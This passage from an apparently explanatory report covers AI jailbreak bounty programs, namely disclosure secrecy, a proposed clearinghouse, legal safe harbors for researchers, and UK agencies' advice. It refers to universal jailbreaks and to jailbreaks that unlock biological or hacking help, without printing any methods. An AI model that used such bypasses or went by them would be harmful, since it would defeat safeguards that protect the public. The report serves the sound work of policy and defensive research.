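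It proposes narrower agreements. Participants would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would preserve most of the benefit of secrecy, because the public doesn't need a working prompt to learn that a jailbreak existed, how many questions it answered and how long the fix took. A general description can still help an attacker, though, so a developer would need to review drafts about biology more strictly than Google reviews those about software.

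Anthropic already has a program with similar terms for jailbreaks that unlock hacking help. Researchers don't sign a non-disclosure agreement, may publish once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic, and may report the jailbreak to other companies. AI Frontiers attributes the contrast with the biological bounty to the pressure on Anthropic after the Fable 5 suspension. The subject matter probably also explains some of it, because software companies can fix the flaws that a hacking jailbreak reveals, but nobody can quickly fix a vulnerability to a pathogen. That difference is a reason to keep the method secret, but not to stop a participant from saying that she won.

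Some jailbreakers keep their methods secret without signing an agreement. In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it. He had refused to join Anthropic's 2025 demo unless the company published the data. His claim is unverified. If it is true, he took much the same precaution that a bounty agreement would have required, without being paid. The public can't check the claim while he withholds the method, just as it can't check a developer's claim that a private bounty produced no winner.

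An independent organization could check both kinds of claim. AI Frontiers suggests a clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them on a common scale and notify every affected developer at once. It would also pay finders from a fund that developers support, and publish figures on how severe the jailbreaks were and how quickly companies fixed them. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the handling of software flaws in a similar way since 1988, and the reporting tool FLARE-AI now sends it reports of AI flaws.

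For biology, a clearinghouse would collect the most dangerous jailbreaks for every major model in one place, making it an attractive target for theft. It could reduce this risk by deleting jailbreaks once developers had blocked them and keeping only the statistics. It would also depend on money from the companies it judged, much as Gray Swan does.

### Legal protection

Researchers worry most about two American laws. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access it has granted. Under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, it can sue someone who gets around technology that controls access to copyrighted work. Some violations of either law are also crimes. It is unclear how far the laws apply to jailbreaks, but when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued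 that the newspaper's research on its model had amounted to hacking.

The Department of Justice adopted a policy in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy is useful, but it doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could change it without a vote in Congress. It also defines the research as testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". It is debatable whether a model has a security flaw when it breaks its developer's rules, for example by sharing a forbidden bread recipe.

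Neither statute requires developers to protect people who test their models, so protection depends largely on what each company promises. Longpre and colleagues propose two such promises. Their proposal builds partly on earlier work on bounties for algorithmic harms, including a 2022 study by the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI.

The first is a legal safe harbor. A developer would promise not to sue anyone who follows its disclosure policy, treat the research as authorized, and waive any terms of service that conflict with it. If someone else sued, the developer would confirm that the researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers would have to stay within scope, report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

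Longpre and colleagues argue that a criminal could not gain protection just by claiming to be a researcher, because protection would depend on the person's conduct, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who had extracted weapons instructions and told nobody would not qualify. The developer also could not have the final word on who had acted in good faith, because it might use that power against researchers who embarrassed it.

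The second promise, a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. This is much harder to offer for biology. A company can wait months to decide whether to sue, but it has to decide quickly whether to suspend a user who keeps asking about pathogens. If anyone could avoid a ban by claiming to do research, developers would lose one of their main defenses against misuse.

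Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this. Universities or nonprofit groups could approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that a developer could trace. Each organization would answer for misuse by the people it approved. Meta already gives researchers access to social media data through the University of Michigan. Or developers could keep suspending accounts but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers. Advance approval is the safer choice for biology, but it would bring back some of the problems of vetting, since independent jailbreakers often have no university to vouch for them.

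Developers had adopted only part of this proposal when Longpre and colleagues reviewed their terms in early 2024. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors, but these mainly covered traditional security research. Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though the limits of that protection remained unclear.

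Legal protection for jailbreakers had not improved much by August 2026. AI Frontiers reported that existing safe harbors may not cover them, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programs that offer safe harbor. Google's rules on prohibited uses have exceptions for educational and scientific work, but those exceptions are not a promise that Google won't sue.

Participants in a jailbreak bounty have more protection because the developer has invited their attacks. Anthropic, for instance, authorizes red teaming through its free model alias. A participant who tries the same attack from her ordinary account probably has the same uncertain protection as any other user.

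Legal scholars warned in 2024, according to AI Frontiers, that a company's records of known risks could later help someone prove negligence, which gives developers a reason not to acknowledge reports. There is no public evidence that any developer has ignored a jailbreak for this reason, and xAI may have been silent because nobody was reading the mailbox. Ignoring reports is also a poor legal defense, because the sender keeps a dated copy.

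### How the programs compare with official advice

In September 2025, the NCSC and the UK AI Security Institute published advice on running bounty and disclosure programs for safeguard bypasses, drawing partly on the institute's experience as a judge in the Arena. The institute's post, *From bugs to bypasses*, treats these programs as an extension of ordinary vulnerability reporting. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the agencies recommend that a developer first have mature security and disclosure processes, because otherwise staff may mishandle the reports. Their other main recommendations, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, are a reasonable test of the current programs.

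| Recommendation | Anthropic's biological bounty | OpenAI's biological bounty | Google's feedback route for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the scope and what counts as success | Mostly; full payment scale unpublished | Partly; no scale for partial success | No test for success |
| Look for weaknesses internally before launch | Yes, with automated attacks and hired testers | Yes, with large automated searches and hired testers | Not a bounty |
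| Make reports easy to track and reproduce | Yes, through a dedicated model alias | Not clear from the public terms | No tracking, and no place to describe the method |

Anthropic does best on this test, though it has not always done so. More internal testing would probably have caught the interface fault and the grader's refusals that caused problems in its public demo.

The British agencies also warned that a bounty doesn't make a model safe by itself and that sorting reports can be expensive. They left several questions for further research, including what incentives participants need, how open a program should be, and how companies should handle attacks that work on several models. OpenAI's strict secrecy and Anthropic's selection of participants therefore don't clearly go against the advice.

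Anthropic and OpenAI both fall short of the standard proposed in AI Frontiers, which calls for narrower secrecy agreements, public rubrics, and year-round reporting routes that cover many kinds of harm. Both companies accept applications for their biological bounties continuously, but neither has a standing bounty for chemical weapons.

AI Frontiers also recommends that developers regularly share jailbreak data and fixes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement would let one company warn the others about a jailbreak that its participants can't disclose, but little is public about how often the companies use it.
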